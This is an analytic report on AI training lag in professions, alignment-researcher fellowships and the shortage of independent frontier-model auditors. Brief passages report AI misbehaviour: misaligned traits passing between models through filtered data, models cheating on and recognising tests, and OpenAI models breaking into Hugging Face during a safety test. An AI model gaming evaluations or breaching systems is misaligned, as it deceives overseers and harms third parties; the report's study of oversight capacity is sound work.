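| Reported no AI teaching | 78 | 42 |
| Taught AI only in electives | 27 | 33 |
| Taught AI in the required curriculum | 61 (37%) | 107 (59%) |

Nearly all the growth was in required teaching. The figures don't include hours, so a single lecture may count. The AAMC's *Curriculum Reports* listed no newer AI survey as of October 2026, so even the best-documented profession has no published count of what its schools have taught since mid-2024.

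Schools elsewhere have moved more slowly. *AI Integration in Spanish Undergraduate Medical Education* found that 10 of Spain's 52 medical schools offered a dedicated AI course and another six included AI in a broader course or its stated aims. The other 36 had no explicit AI content. Several of the dedicated courses were electives worth 3 of the degree's 360 credits.

The accreditation rule comes from the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits American MD programmes. In June 2024 the committee listed AI among ten challenges for medical education, according to the LCME. It approved a new structure for its curriculum standard in February 2025, took public comments from October 2025 to January 2026, and gave final approval in February 2026. The rule takes effect on 1 July 2027, three years after the committee first listed AI as a challenge, even though the change was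 fairly uncontroversial.

The LCME weakened its wording on AI between the draft and the final text. The draft that LCME (2025) put out for comment called for education and experiential learning "in the appropriate use of artificial intelligence". The final text, in the LCME's *Functions and Structure of a Medical School* (2026), changed this to "in understanding the appropriate use", which a school could probably satisfy with lectures. The committee's draft standards for 2028–29 keep the weaker version. Reviewers normally make a full visit to each school every eight years, so a school visited in spring 2027 might not have another full visit until 2035.

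The AAMC has also published *AI Competencies Across the Learning Continuum*, a national framework for what to teach medical students, trainees and practising doctors about AI. The AAMC set out to cover basic concepts, ethics and law, and the ability to use and evaluate AI tools.

*Step 1 Content Outline and Specifications* lists ten disciplines, from pathology to genetics, for the first part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and AI is not yet among them. The exam's owners are studying what doctors do at work so they can update the outline. USMLE (2026) reports that experts finished the first phase of the study in January, but a survey of doctors and its analysis are still to come. The announcement doesn't mention AI.

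Examiners can move much faster under pressure. In 2025 the US health and education secretaries demanded more teaching and compulsory assessment of nutrition. The LCME added nutrition to its draft standard that September, and in June 2026 the examiners strengthened nutrition questions in all three parts of the licensing exam, according to USMLE (2026). They didn't have to change the outline, because the exam had covered nutrition for years. Testing AI would require new questions on a subject that few question writers have taught.

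### Law and accounting

The American Bar Association addressed working lawyers' use of generative AI before it addressed students'. In July 2024 it issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics opinion on the technology. Under the opinion, lawyers don't have to become AI experts, but they must understand the abilities and limits of any tool they use. They must also protect clients' confidential information, check the output as closely as the task demands, and charge only for time they actually spent. Managers must set rules for their firms and train their staff. The opinion interprets model rules that each state adopts in its own form, so it is influential but not binding, and it doesn't cover what schools should teach.

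The evidence on law schools is limited. An ABA task force surveyed them in early 2024, and 29 of the roughly 200 ABA-accredited schools replied. About 55 per cent of those 29 offered a class on AI. Schools with such classes were probably more likely to reply, so the true share was presumably lower, though it has presumably risen since.

Case Western Reserve University in Ohio was the first American law school to require all first-year students to earn a certificate in legal AI, starting in February 2025, according to National Magazine's *Re-educating law schools*. Canadian schools offered only optional courses at the time. The new US bar exam does not include AI as a subject.

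Accounting has no school survey on the AAMC's scale. Since January 2024, candidates for its American licensing exam have been able to choose a paper on information systems and controls, but the profession's bodies agreed that plan in 2020. AACSB, which accredits many accounting programmes, has asked since 2018 for skills in data analysis and new technology, but schools can meet that standard without generative AI. Certificates in auditing AI exist, but they are for people already at work.

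### Computing

Computer science departments taught AI as a subject for decades before ChatGPT. Their new problem is how to train ordinary programmers whose tools write much of the code.

The national guidelines for computer science are fully revised about every eleven years. ACM's Curriculum 68 had full successors in 1978, 1991, 2001 and 2013, with an interim update in 2008. ACM and two other societies then produced Computer Science Curricula 2023. Its committee started work in 2021, before ChatGPT, but included a chapter on generative AI. The 2023 guidelines allot AI 12 of the 270 lecture hours that every student should have, compared with 10 of 308 in 2013. Like Curriculum 68, they are only recommendations.

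Software engineering has taken longer to adapt its training. Vonderhaar, Towhidnejad and Ochoa (2026), in *WIP*, compared the documents that universities use to plan software engineering degrees. The current guide to the software engineering body of knowledge treats AI as part of the field's foundations, although the 2014 edition did not mention it. Neither the 2014 curriculum guidelines nor the model of the skills a software engineer should have lists AI as an important area.

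Vonderhaar and colleagues propose adding two skill areas to that model. AI literacy would cover writing prompts, judging output quality, and ethical use. AI development would cover statistics, data preparation, several kinds of model, and testing. The three academics based their proposal on a short literature review, and no society has adopted it. ABET's proposed rule on the responsible use of AI is further along.

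### What slows schools down

Teachers are the first constraint on rebuilding training. Zheng (2025), in *AI Education in Higher Education*, argues that teachers must first learn about AI, then try it in their own classes, and only then redesign a curriculum. In Bangladesh, Sultana, Samad and colleagues (2026), in *Bangladesh's AI Readiness*, examined 35 computing and related programmes and interviewed 59 students, teachers and employees. They found dated courses, little retraining for staff and too little computing equipment. The researchers all work in or come from the system they studied, which gave them access but may have influenced their conclusions.

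Students don't make up for the missing teachers. Zheng observes that they often adopt AI before their teachers do, but Benjamin Perrin, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, told National Magazine that few of his first-year students could use it effectively. Both are probably right, since a chatbot is easy to start using even though its errors are hard to recognize.

Degrees are also full, so any new module displaces something, and Vonderhaar and colleagues leave open what a software engineering degree should lose. In *The Capability Ladder*, Memari and Rudolph (2026) avoid the problem by changing assignments inside existing courses. In their example for beginners, students may use AI to write a first draft of a program, but they must hand in their prompts, explain two errors the AI made, write their own tests and fix a bug live. This takes no extra lecture time but requires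 more marking. Memari and Rudolph tried their wider framework in a single course over two semesters, so nobody knows yet whether it produces better programmers.

Approval adds years, and the content can go out of date before it reaches students. One group of teachers cited by Vonderhaar and colleagues ran a course on engineering AI systems four times and concluded that they had to keep changing the material. The LCME dealt with this by writing a rule so general that new models won't make it obsolete, but a school can satisfy such a rule by doing very little. A detailed rule would require more of schools but would soon be out of date.

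### Using AI and judging it

Using an AI tool and judging whether it is safe are different skills. Suppose a hospital buys software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A doctor can know where the warning appears and what to do next without being able to judge the software. To judge it, she needs to ask whether anybody tested it on patients like hers, how many cases it misses, how many false alarms it raises, and whether the last update changed any of this.

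The available figures suggest that schools teach much less of the second skill, testing AI tools. In the AAMC's 2024 survey, about 60 schools reported required teaching on basic concepts, and about 60 on ethics and law. Forty-one covered AI in patient care, and 31 covered processing, analysing and evaluating data, the closest topic to testing a tool. Fewer than 85 schools answered each question, so the real numbers could be higher. None of the topics was specifically about checking whether a tool is safe.

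In surveys described in *Bridging the AI-Literacy Gap in Health Care*, only 6 per cent of 3,018 Turkish medical students felt able to explain AI's features and risks to a patient. A compulsory course doesn't necessarily help. In *Perceived artificial intelligence readiness in medical and health sciences education*, a Saudi survey of 1,221 people, 41 per cent had a required AI course, but 40 per cent totally disagreed that such courses prepared them to apply AI in health care. These are opinions, and students' confidence, whether high or low, is a poor guide to their competence.

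Computing students learn more about testing, because testing software is part of the job. Under quality assurance, Vonderhaar and colleagues list testing, performance measures, ethical use and data drift (a model getting worse as the world departs from its training data). But a graduate could master all four without learning to spot a model that passes its tests by exploiting them. Sultana and colleagues found almost no teaching of AI ethics in Bangladesh. Future specialists mostly learn about alignment in short courses outside the degree system.

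### The loss of junior work

Schools have never taught everything a professional needs. New lawyers learned the rest by reviewing documents, new accountants by checking entries, and new programmers by fixing small bugs. The work was dull, but after reviewing a few hundred contracts a lawyer could recognise an unusual clause. AI now does much of this work in minutes. Some argue that if firms stop giving these tasks to beginners, in fifteen years they will have no experienced people to check the AI.

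The argument holds only if beginners are losing this work and learned judgement from it. The evidence on jobs is mixed. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in US payroll records that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers did much better. Memari and Rudolph list other causes from the same period, including higher interest rates, a correction after overhiring in the pandemic, offshoring, and a tax change that made American programmers more expensive. The Stanford economists found a similar pattern when they compared workers within the same companies, so a general downturn can't easily explain it. But a company cutting costs may cut its beginners first, with or without AI.

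By contrast, American firms were hiring first-year lawyers at record levels in late 2025, and accounting firms couldn't find enough beginners, according to *AI requires a rethink of the apprenticeship model for knowledge professionals* (Hasker, 2025). Hasker runs Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to both professions, so he has a reason to be reassuring. Large law firms also recruit students about two years before they start, so hiring in 2025 partly reflects decisions made in 2023.

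A firm can employ as many beginners as before and still give them less to learn from, so hiring figures don't settle the question. Nandan Nelivigi, a partner at the law firm White & Case, told Hasker that young lawyers used to learn by watching colleagues in meetings, whereas work with AI happens on one person's screen. He thinks firms need new training to replace what they are losing. Hasker's company surveyed nearly 2,300 professionals and found that 81 per cent had used AI to start or edit work, but only 22 per cent had an employer with a clear AI strategy.

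Some direct evidence suggests that people learn less when AI does the work. In an experiment that Anthropic researchers published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers worked with a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67 per cent. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who just took its code. The exercise was short, and nobody retested the programmers months later.

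Experienced people may lose skills too. Before four Polish clinics introduced an AI aid, their doctors found potentially cancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without the aid. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop.

But the old tasks may not have been very good training. Jordan Furlong, a legal consultant quoted by National Magazine, would rather new lawyers spent that time with clients. Hasker expects beginners to take on harder work sooner by checking what AI produces. That could work, but they have to know what a good contract looks like before they can find faults in a draft. Firms would have to teach this deliberately, for example with practice documents containing planted errors, much as instructors gave pilots faults to handle in a simulator.

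Since 2025 a growing number of American states have let people qualify as accountants with a bachelor's degree and two years of work, instead of a fifth year of study and one year of work. The change is meant to attract more recruits, but it is risky because it relies more on early work experience just as AI may be making that experience less useful.

### The five dates

Medicine's training lag for generative AI will be about four and a half years if the accreditation rule starts on time.

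| Date | Medicine | Law | Accounting | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 2022 |
| First organised course | 2023 at the latest | 2024 at the latest | Unknown | Before 2022, for AI as a subject |
| Common standard | 2026: AAMC competencies | 2024: ABA opinion, on conduct only | None known | 2023 for computer science, none for software engineering |
| Requirement by accreditors | Due July 2027 | None known | None known | Proposed, with a vote due in autumn 2027 |
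| Topic in the licensing exam | None | None | None known | Most programmers need no licence |
| Coverage | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Training lag | About 4½ years | No end date after 4 years | No end date after 4 years | No end date after 4 years |

Medicine's lag looks very short next to the 19 years for laboratory diagnosis, but it depends on the starting date. In 2018, US regulators allowed the first AI system to diagnose an eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, and counting from then would double the lag. The requirement is also a single phrase in a long document, and no exam tests it.

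Students who enter medical school in summer 2027 will graduate in 2031. If only they and later graduates had AI training, half of American doctors would have it by about 2049, assuming 35-year careers as before. The date should be much earlier, because most of the surveyed schools already taught some AI by 2024 and working doctors can take courses. In November 2025 the American Medical Association's delegates voted to seek more AI training for practising doctors as well as students (Henry, 2025, *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum*). The new accreditation rule doesn't require doctors who are already licensed to take it.

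## Training people who understand AI alignment, 2015–2026

American medical schools must teach their students about AI from July 2027, but no accreditor, examiner or licensing board decides what an alignment researcher has to know. Employers set their own hiring standards, as software companies do. The field also had no professional schools to reform, so its members built their own courses, mostly outside universities.

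In a comment on McAleese's (2025) count of the field, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a researcher guessed from memory that at most 30 people in 2015 worked on what he would have called existential risk from AI. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes, dates the oldest of them to 2018. Alignment therefore has a first organised course but no common standard or requirement, so its training lag has no end date.

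The AI safety community partly chose to train people outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that trains young researchers, funds them and lets them publish their own findings as new models come out. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect AI to take off within two years may feel they have no time to spend on writing. They work faster this way but miss criticism from reviewers who don't share their assumptions.

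### Routes into the field

Doctoral study is the slowest route. A student joins a professor's group, usually for four to six years, and learns by working on the group's problems. McAleese's list includes 14 university groups in technical safety, with about 125 people in total, a fifth of everyone he counts in technical safety.

In a mentored fellowship, a beginner works on a research project for a few months under an experienced researcher. One of the largest is MATS, which offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing and free housing. Its mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and from independent research groups. Its subjects range from experiments on models to policy and biosecurity.

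According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), 2,210 people completed applications for about 120 places in summer 2026, nearly twice the number of applicants four cohorts earlier. Language models screened out the weakest applicants and graded the rest. For experimental work, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. The top 600 or so could then apply to individual mentors, who ranked them. Pivotal, a smaller fellowship with 129 alumni, accepts about 3 per cent of its applicants and says similar programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent.

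AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's fellows don't need a doctorate, and they spend four months on a project that a staff member has proposed. In one project, a model that showed a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers showed the same preference, but only when both had started from the same base model. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the fellows had strictly filtered the data. This is worrying because developers often train new models on the output of older ones.

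OpenAI (2026) started a pilot fellowship of nearly five months on 14 September. Fellows must produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset, but have no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

Bootcamps teach the technical skills that fellowships expect participants to have already. ARENA (2026) ran a five-week course in London in May and June. After an optional first week on neural networks, participants spent a week each on the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations, and finished with a project. On average, they rated their skill at evaluations 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it, and estimated that learning the material alone would have taken nearly ten weeks. This course and ARENA's January course, which had 29 participants, trained 55 people in total.

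Online courses reach far more people. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, and student-run reading groups are still a common first step. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants in 2022, 3,500 in 2024 and more than 10,000 in total, including those who studied biosecurity. ML4Good (2026) runs nine-day camps for people who have already taken such a course or joined a university group.

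| Programme | Length | Intake | Share accepted | What graduates do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 3 months | About 120 a cohort | 5% | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in the field |
| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | Unknown | Over 35% joined Anthropic |
| ARENA | 5 weeks | 55 in two 2026 courses | 5% (summer) | 6 of the 26 summer finishers had jobs in the field |
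| ML4Good | 9 days | About 20 a camp | Unknown | Unknown |
| BlueDot Impact | Online, part-time | Over 10,000 since 2022 | Unknown | "100s" work on making AI go well |

### Do the programmes work?

The outcome figures look good, but they don't show what the training added. All six of the ARENA participants with jobs in the field had found those jobs before the course began.

MATS reported in an earlier call for applicants that 80 per cent of alumni from before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. The newer figure of 75 per cent includes more recent alumni, who may need more time to find such work, or jobs may have become harder to get. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, by Christopher Clay, covers 647 alumni of nine fellowships and also puts the share at about 80 per cent. Clay warns that he judged quickly who counted as working in AI safety, and he could include only people who mention their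 fellowship on LinkedIn. About 11 per cent had gone on to another fellowship. He estimated that around 30 alumni worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, so the training supplies some staff for building more powerful models.

None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. The audit quotes BlueDot Impact's claim that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but no definition of such a role is given. A quarter of 10,000 graduates would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* puts the number working on AI in the hundreds. Both claims can be true only if the 25 per cent applies to a minority of graduates or most of the roles have little to do with AI.

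Some of a fellowship's value comes from helping employers notice people. In a 2025 survey, MATS (2026) asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The 123 people who replied were probably more successful than the alumni who didn't.

The audit proposes comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference in their careers would be good evidence of the programme's effect. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the main aim is to get strong people into the field quickly, including some who would have arrived anyway. He also objected to allocating places at random, because weaker cohorts would be harmful when there may be only a few years left to prepare. But the proposed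 comparison needs no change to admissions, since the programmes already have the scores. They would mainly need to settle how they may use applicants' data, and to pool their results because each cohort is small.

### Counting the field

McAleese estimated that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, and 1,100 in 2025. He listed the organisations in the field and made an informed guess at the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and research.

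| Work | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The growth rates in the table are calculated directly from the two counts. Doubling in three years, for example, is 26 per cent a year, because 1.26³ is about 2. McAleese's rate for technical staff is lower, at 21 per cent, because he fitted a curve to every year from 2010 to 2025 and growth was slow until about 2020. He also assumed that each organisation had always been its present size, which overstates the size of the early field and understates its growth. For example, he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company was founded.

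The raw counts probably exaggerate growth, because the 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the older list. Including every organisation on the new list that existed in 2022 raises the 2022 count of technical staff from 300 to 386 and lowers growth to 16 per cent a year. That rate is too low because it leaves out any expansion within existing organisations. The true rate for technical staff is probably between 16 and 26 per cent, unless the big companies' teams have grown much faster than McAleese's figures show.

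McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, which surprised several readers. One noticed that his estimates for past years kept rising as he found people who had already been in the field. If that pattern continues, the field could have had roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff in 2025, 50 to 100 per cent more than he estimated. McAleese accepted that he might have undercounted the companies, and that many of their staff may work on safety part of the time.

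The closest thing to a count for 2026 is much rougher. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States design, train, adapt or deploy AI systems. That is about 860 for every technical safety researcher in McAleese's worldwide count, or 430 if the true count is twice as high. Most of these people never work with a frontier model, so the ratio doesn't show how many safety researchers the world needs. Growth rates are a more useful comparison. One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of staff who make models more capable grows by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If so, technical safety staff are a shrinking share of the total.

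### Too few supervisors

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They said plenty of talented juniors were entering the field but few senior researchers could supervise them. Even organisations with money to hire had to stop hiring when their senior staff could not supervise more juniors properly.

Organisations therefore hired mainly people who needed little supervision, and relied on references from researchers they trusted. A three-month fellowship was often too short to show whether somebody could work independently or had only carried out a mentor's ideas well. AI tools have raised the standard further. Experienced engineers notice when a coding system produces a bad design, while juniors often accept it. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

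People working inside an AI company learn skills that a fellowship can't teach. For example, a change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may also make it worse at following instructions or writing code, and engineers there have to balance these effects in a live product. The companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing staff.

These were one interviewer's impressions of a small group that MATS chose. MATS runs a fellowship, so it benefits from the advice that employers should want longer trials and detailed mentor references. But it is unlikely to have invented the conclusion that employers can't absorb the juniors it trains, so that conclusion deserves more weight.

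### How fast supervisors can multiply

A simple model shows how much the shortage could slow growth. Suppose 100 senior researchers each supervise two trainees, half of the trainees stay in the field, and those who stay need three years to become supervisors themselves. After three years there are 100 new supervisors, making 200. The senior group doubles every three years, or grows 26 per cent a year. In general, if nobody senior leaves,

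annual growth = (1 + trainees per supervisor × share who stay)^(1 ÷ years of training) − 1

Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | Growth a year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 3 |
| One trainee per supervisor | 14% | 5.1 |
| Three trainees per supervisor | 36% | 2.3 |
| 80% of trainees stay | 38% | 2.2 |
| Two years of training | 41% | 2 |
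| Five years of training | 15% | 5 |
| A tenth of supervisors leave each year | 20% | 3.8 |
| One experienced outsider joins each year for every ten supervisors | 34% | 2.4 |

The inputs are invented, so the match with the 26 per cent growth in McAleese's technical counts is a coincidence. Some evidence bears on the inputs, though. MATS places about 120 fellows with 100 mentors, or about one each, but those mentors have other work, and a full-time manager could probably take on more. Most alumni stay in the field, but staying is much easier than becoming a supervisor, so assuming that half do so may be optimistic. Three years is a guess between a doctorate, which takes longer, and the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who was running Apollo Research by 2023, two years after MATS began. He credits MATS with the organisation's existence.

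The assumptions also affect one another. Giving every supervisor a third trainee raises growth to 36 per cent only if the teaching stays as good. If each trainee then gets less attention and only a third of trainees stay, growth falls back to 26 per cent, and the organisation has paid for 50 per cent more trainees without gaining any extra supervisors. Replacing juniors with AI would leave fewer supervisors three years later.

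### Able people without jobs

Some people think the field is limited mainly by a lack of organisations, and of the money and founders to start them, rather than by a lack of supervision. Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that much talent goes unused because existing organisations grow too slowly, though he admitted he was biased, having just started one. Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, thinks many lines of research could absorb more people. He points out that the leading AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year without seeming to worry about diluting their quality.

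*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes far more candidates than the programmes can take. *Stop Applying And Get To Work*, written by someone who began changing careers in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly on applications, concludes that beginners have almost no chance of getting "entry-level" posts. However, low acceptance rates overstate the surplus because the same people apply to several programmes. Someone who applied to five programmes that each accept 4 per cent of applicants would have an 18 per cent chance of at least one place if the decisions were independent.

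There is better evidence that programmes turn away good people. According to the audit, a senior researcher compared early and later ratings of 60 junior colleagues. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. The two who eventually did best had started as "somewhat above average" and "below average". If programmes use such early impressions to decide who gets a place, they will turn away some of the strongest candidates.

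The number of graduates is also hard to reconcile with the number of posts. The audit cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. If 80 per cent stayed in the field, at least 1,600 people would join in one year, more than McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Under the model's assumptions, a technical workforce of 600 with one supervisor for every two trainees would take on fewer than 200 new trainees a year, or fewer than 400 if the workforce is twice as large. Either the field is much bigger than anyone has counted, or many of this year's fellows will return to their studies, take another fellowship or leave.

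Some employers may lack supervisors while others lack open posts. Some large organisations told MATS that they could have supervised more people but that internal headcount limits stopped them. At those organisations, more money or a change of policy would lead directly to hiring. A small research group with funds but no spare senior staff would gain little from another grant. Founding new organisations creates posts, but each one needs at least one experienced leader, who usually has to leave a job where they were already supervising others.

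Recruiting experienced people from other fields would help on both counts, and in the model even a modest flow appears to make a difference. ARENA's summer course included twelve people who held or were studying for doctorates, some in fields as distant as epidemiology and particle physics. But people who switch fields take most of the risk themselves. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that a candidate's odds depend on how many others are applying and how good they are, which the candidate can't see, and that mid-career professionals have the most to lose if they misjudge those odds.

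## Auditors and regulators for advanced AI, 2023–2026

Nobody licenses alignment researchers or the outsiders who check AI companies. Lawmakers in several American states and in Congress now want many more of these outsiders. Policy researchers usually call them independent verification organisations, which are neither developers nor government agencies and would audit AI companies under a law. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff such bodies under the strictest proposal, and that training more may take longer than many people realise.

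### Who checks frontier models now

The best-known outside evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Beth Barnes started after leaving OpenAI in 2022. It had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. METR's website lists 27 technical staff and six in operations, besides its leaders and policy team. In March it advertised a research post at $285,548 to $503,116 a year, according to the job board Jobera (2026). By September it was offering up to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating computer break-ins, according to Ottenheimer's *METR DFIR Role* (2026). These salaries are close to what AI companies pay, but METR can't offer shares.

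METR did not regard its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as audits. It had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to publish what it found, and never tested the final version of GPT-4. It has since gained much more access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

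In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, who have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, the evaluator Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

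The British and US governments have their own testers. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, and it has advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is less than half the top of METR's. The US government opened a similar institute within its standards agency, NIST, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Both institutes began by testing models with the developers' agreement and had no power to require testing.

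The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models and has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers and policy officials as well as technical specialists.

These organisations are linked. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems, and the British institute helps fund METR. If METR can't hire, the AI Office has less expert help too.

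### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that AI companies were giving them days rather than weeks to study a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reported that several testers often had to share one connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit. The complaints came a week after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

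Extra staff would not solve this problem. An evaluator would need thirty people to do in five days what ten people can do in fifteen, and they would all be waiting to use the same capped connection.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the tests were short because they were voluntary. Companies choose whether to let testers in, so the testers have to stay on good terms with them. Chan also said that models were cheating more and learning to recognise tests.

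Good tests have become expensive too. A client asked Chris Canal's evaluation company, EquiStamp, to build a harder version of a popular hacking test, using serious software flaws that nobody has published. Canal said a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market, where he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of building the test.

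Placing evaluators inside a company gives them more time and data, but the company can still restrict what they publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help rival developers, which may well be true. METR had secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Outsiders still can't check the reasoning, so they have to rely on the judgement of a few METR researchers.

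Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thinks testing before release comes too late, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. Testing earlier would be sensible, but evaluators would have more models to examine.

### What the laws would require

American proposals for compulsory AI audits date back at least to SB 1047, a California bill that failed in 2024. The first draft of New York's RAISE Act, in 2025, also required audits, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the governor signed the act. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to pass an audit requirement.

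| Law or bill | What outside auditors would check | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Whether companies keep their own safety promises | Passed in July |
| Mass Wins Act (Massachusetts) | Compliance with safety practices every year, and the risk of catastrophe from models about every four months | The two chambers were negotiating a final text |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Whether the largest developers' risk controls are good enough | Introduced, but unlikely to pass in this Congress |

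Some of these duties are much harder than others. To judge whether a company has kept its own promises, an auditor needs the promises, the records and access to staff. A company that promises little is easy to audit and may pass easily. The Massachusetts bill would also give auditors access to models before release, let them question the companies, and require them to form their own view of how dangerous each model is. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column in CPA Practice Advisor, complains that even the Illinois law depends on a profession that does not exist. That is a little unfair, since METR and others already do similar work, but they are few and follow no common standard.

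Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are drafting a bill that accounts for the shortage. Jacobs told Irwin that the government would do some of the checking until enough independent organisations existed. Europe's device certifiers had no such interim arrangement when their stricter rules arrived, and manufacturers waited years for certificates.

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI because the system for checking compliance was not ready. AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing now has until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026. AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts, has until 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027. The amendment that changed the dates, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's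 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, guidance was missing, and some countries had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. So Europe was short of standards and institutions as well as inspectors. The extra time will also help the notified bodies, the private certifiers that must check many of the products in the second group. Most companies in the first group may assess their own systems.

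The delay did not affect the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Under a code of practice that the Commission approved in 2025, developers of the most capable models commit to having independent outsiders evaluate them. A developer can skip this step if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable for a young field, but it means the shortage of evaluators can excuse a company from outside evaluation.

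The AI Act also contains the nearest thing to a general training requirement for AI. As first enacted, it required companies that supply or use AI systems to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. This AI-literacy duty took effect in February 2025, just over two years after ChatGPT's release. It set no syllabus, minimum hours or examination. It was aimed at people who use AI, and a company could meet it without training anybody to audit a model. In the same proposal as the delay, the Commission asked to soften it into a duty on governments to encourage such training.

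### An estimate of sixty person-years

If a law like the one proposed in Massachusetts covered eight companies and each needed three evaluations a year, there would be 24 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took ten people three months, it would take 2.5 person-years of work, and all 24 would take 60. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Person-years needed |
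|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Teams of six, like METR's at Anthropic | 36 |
| One month for each evaluation | 20 |
| One extra audit a year at each company, of the same size | 80 |
| A fifth of staff time spent on training and building tests | 75 |
| Sixteen companies | 120 |

Three months is a reasonable guess for the length of an evaluation. METR began its four-company pilot in February 2026 and published a report on the risks in May. But the pilot covered only misalignment in agents that the companies used internally, so a full evaluation that also included hacking, biological weapons and information security would take more people or more time.

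Peak demand for auditors would be higher than the average. If all eight companies had the same deadlines, auditors would work on eight evaluations at once, with 80 people busy for three months out of every four. A regulator could avoid this by staggering the deadlines, though companies would still choose when to release new models.

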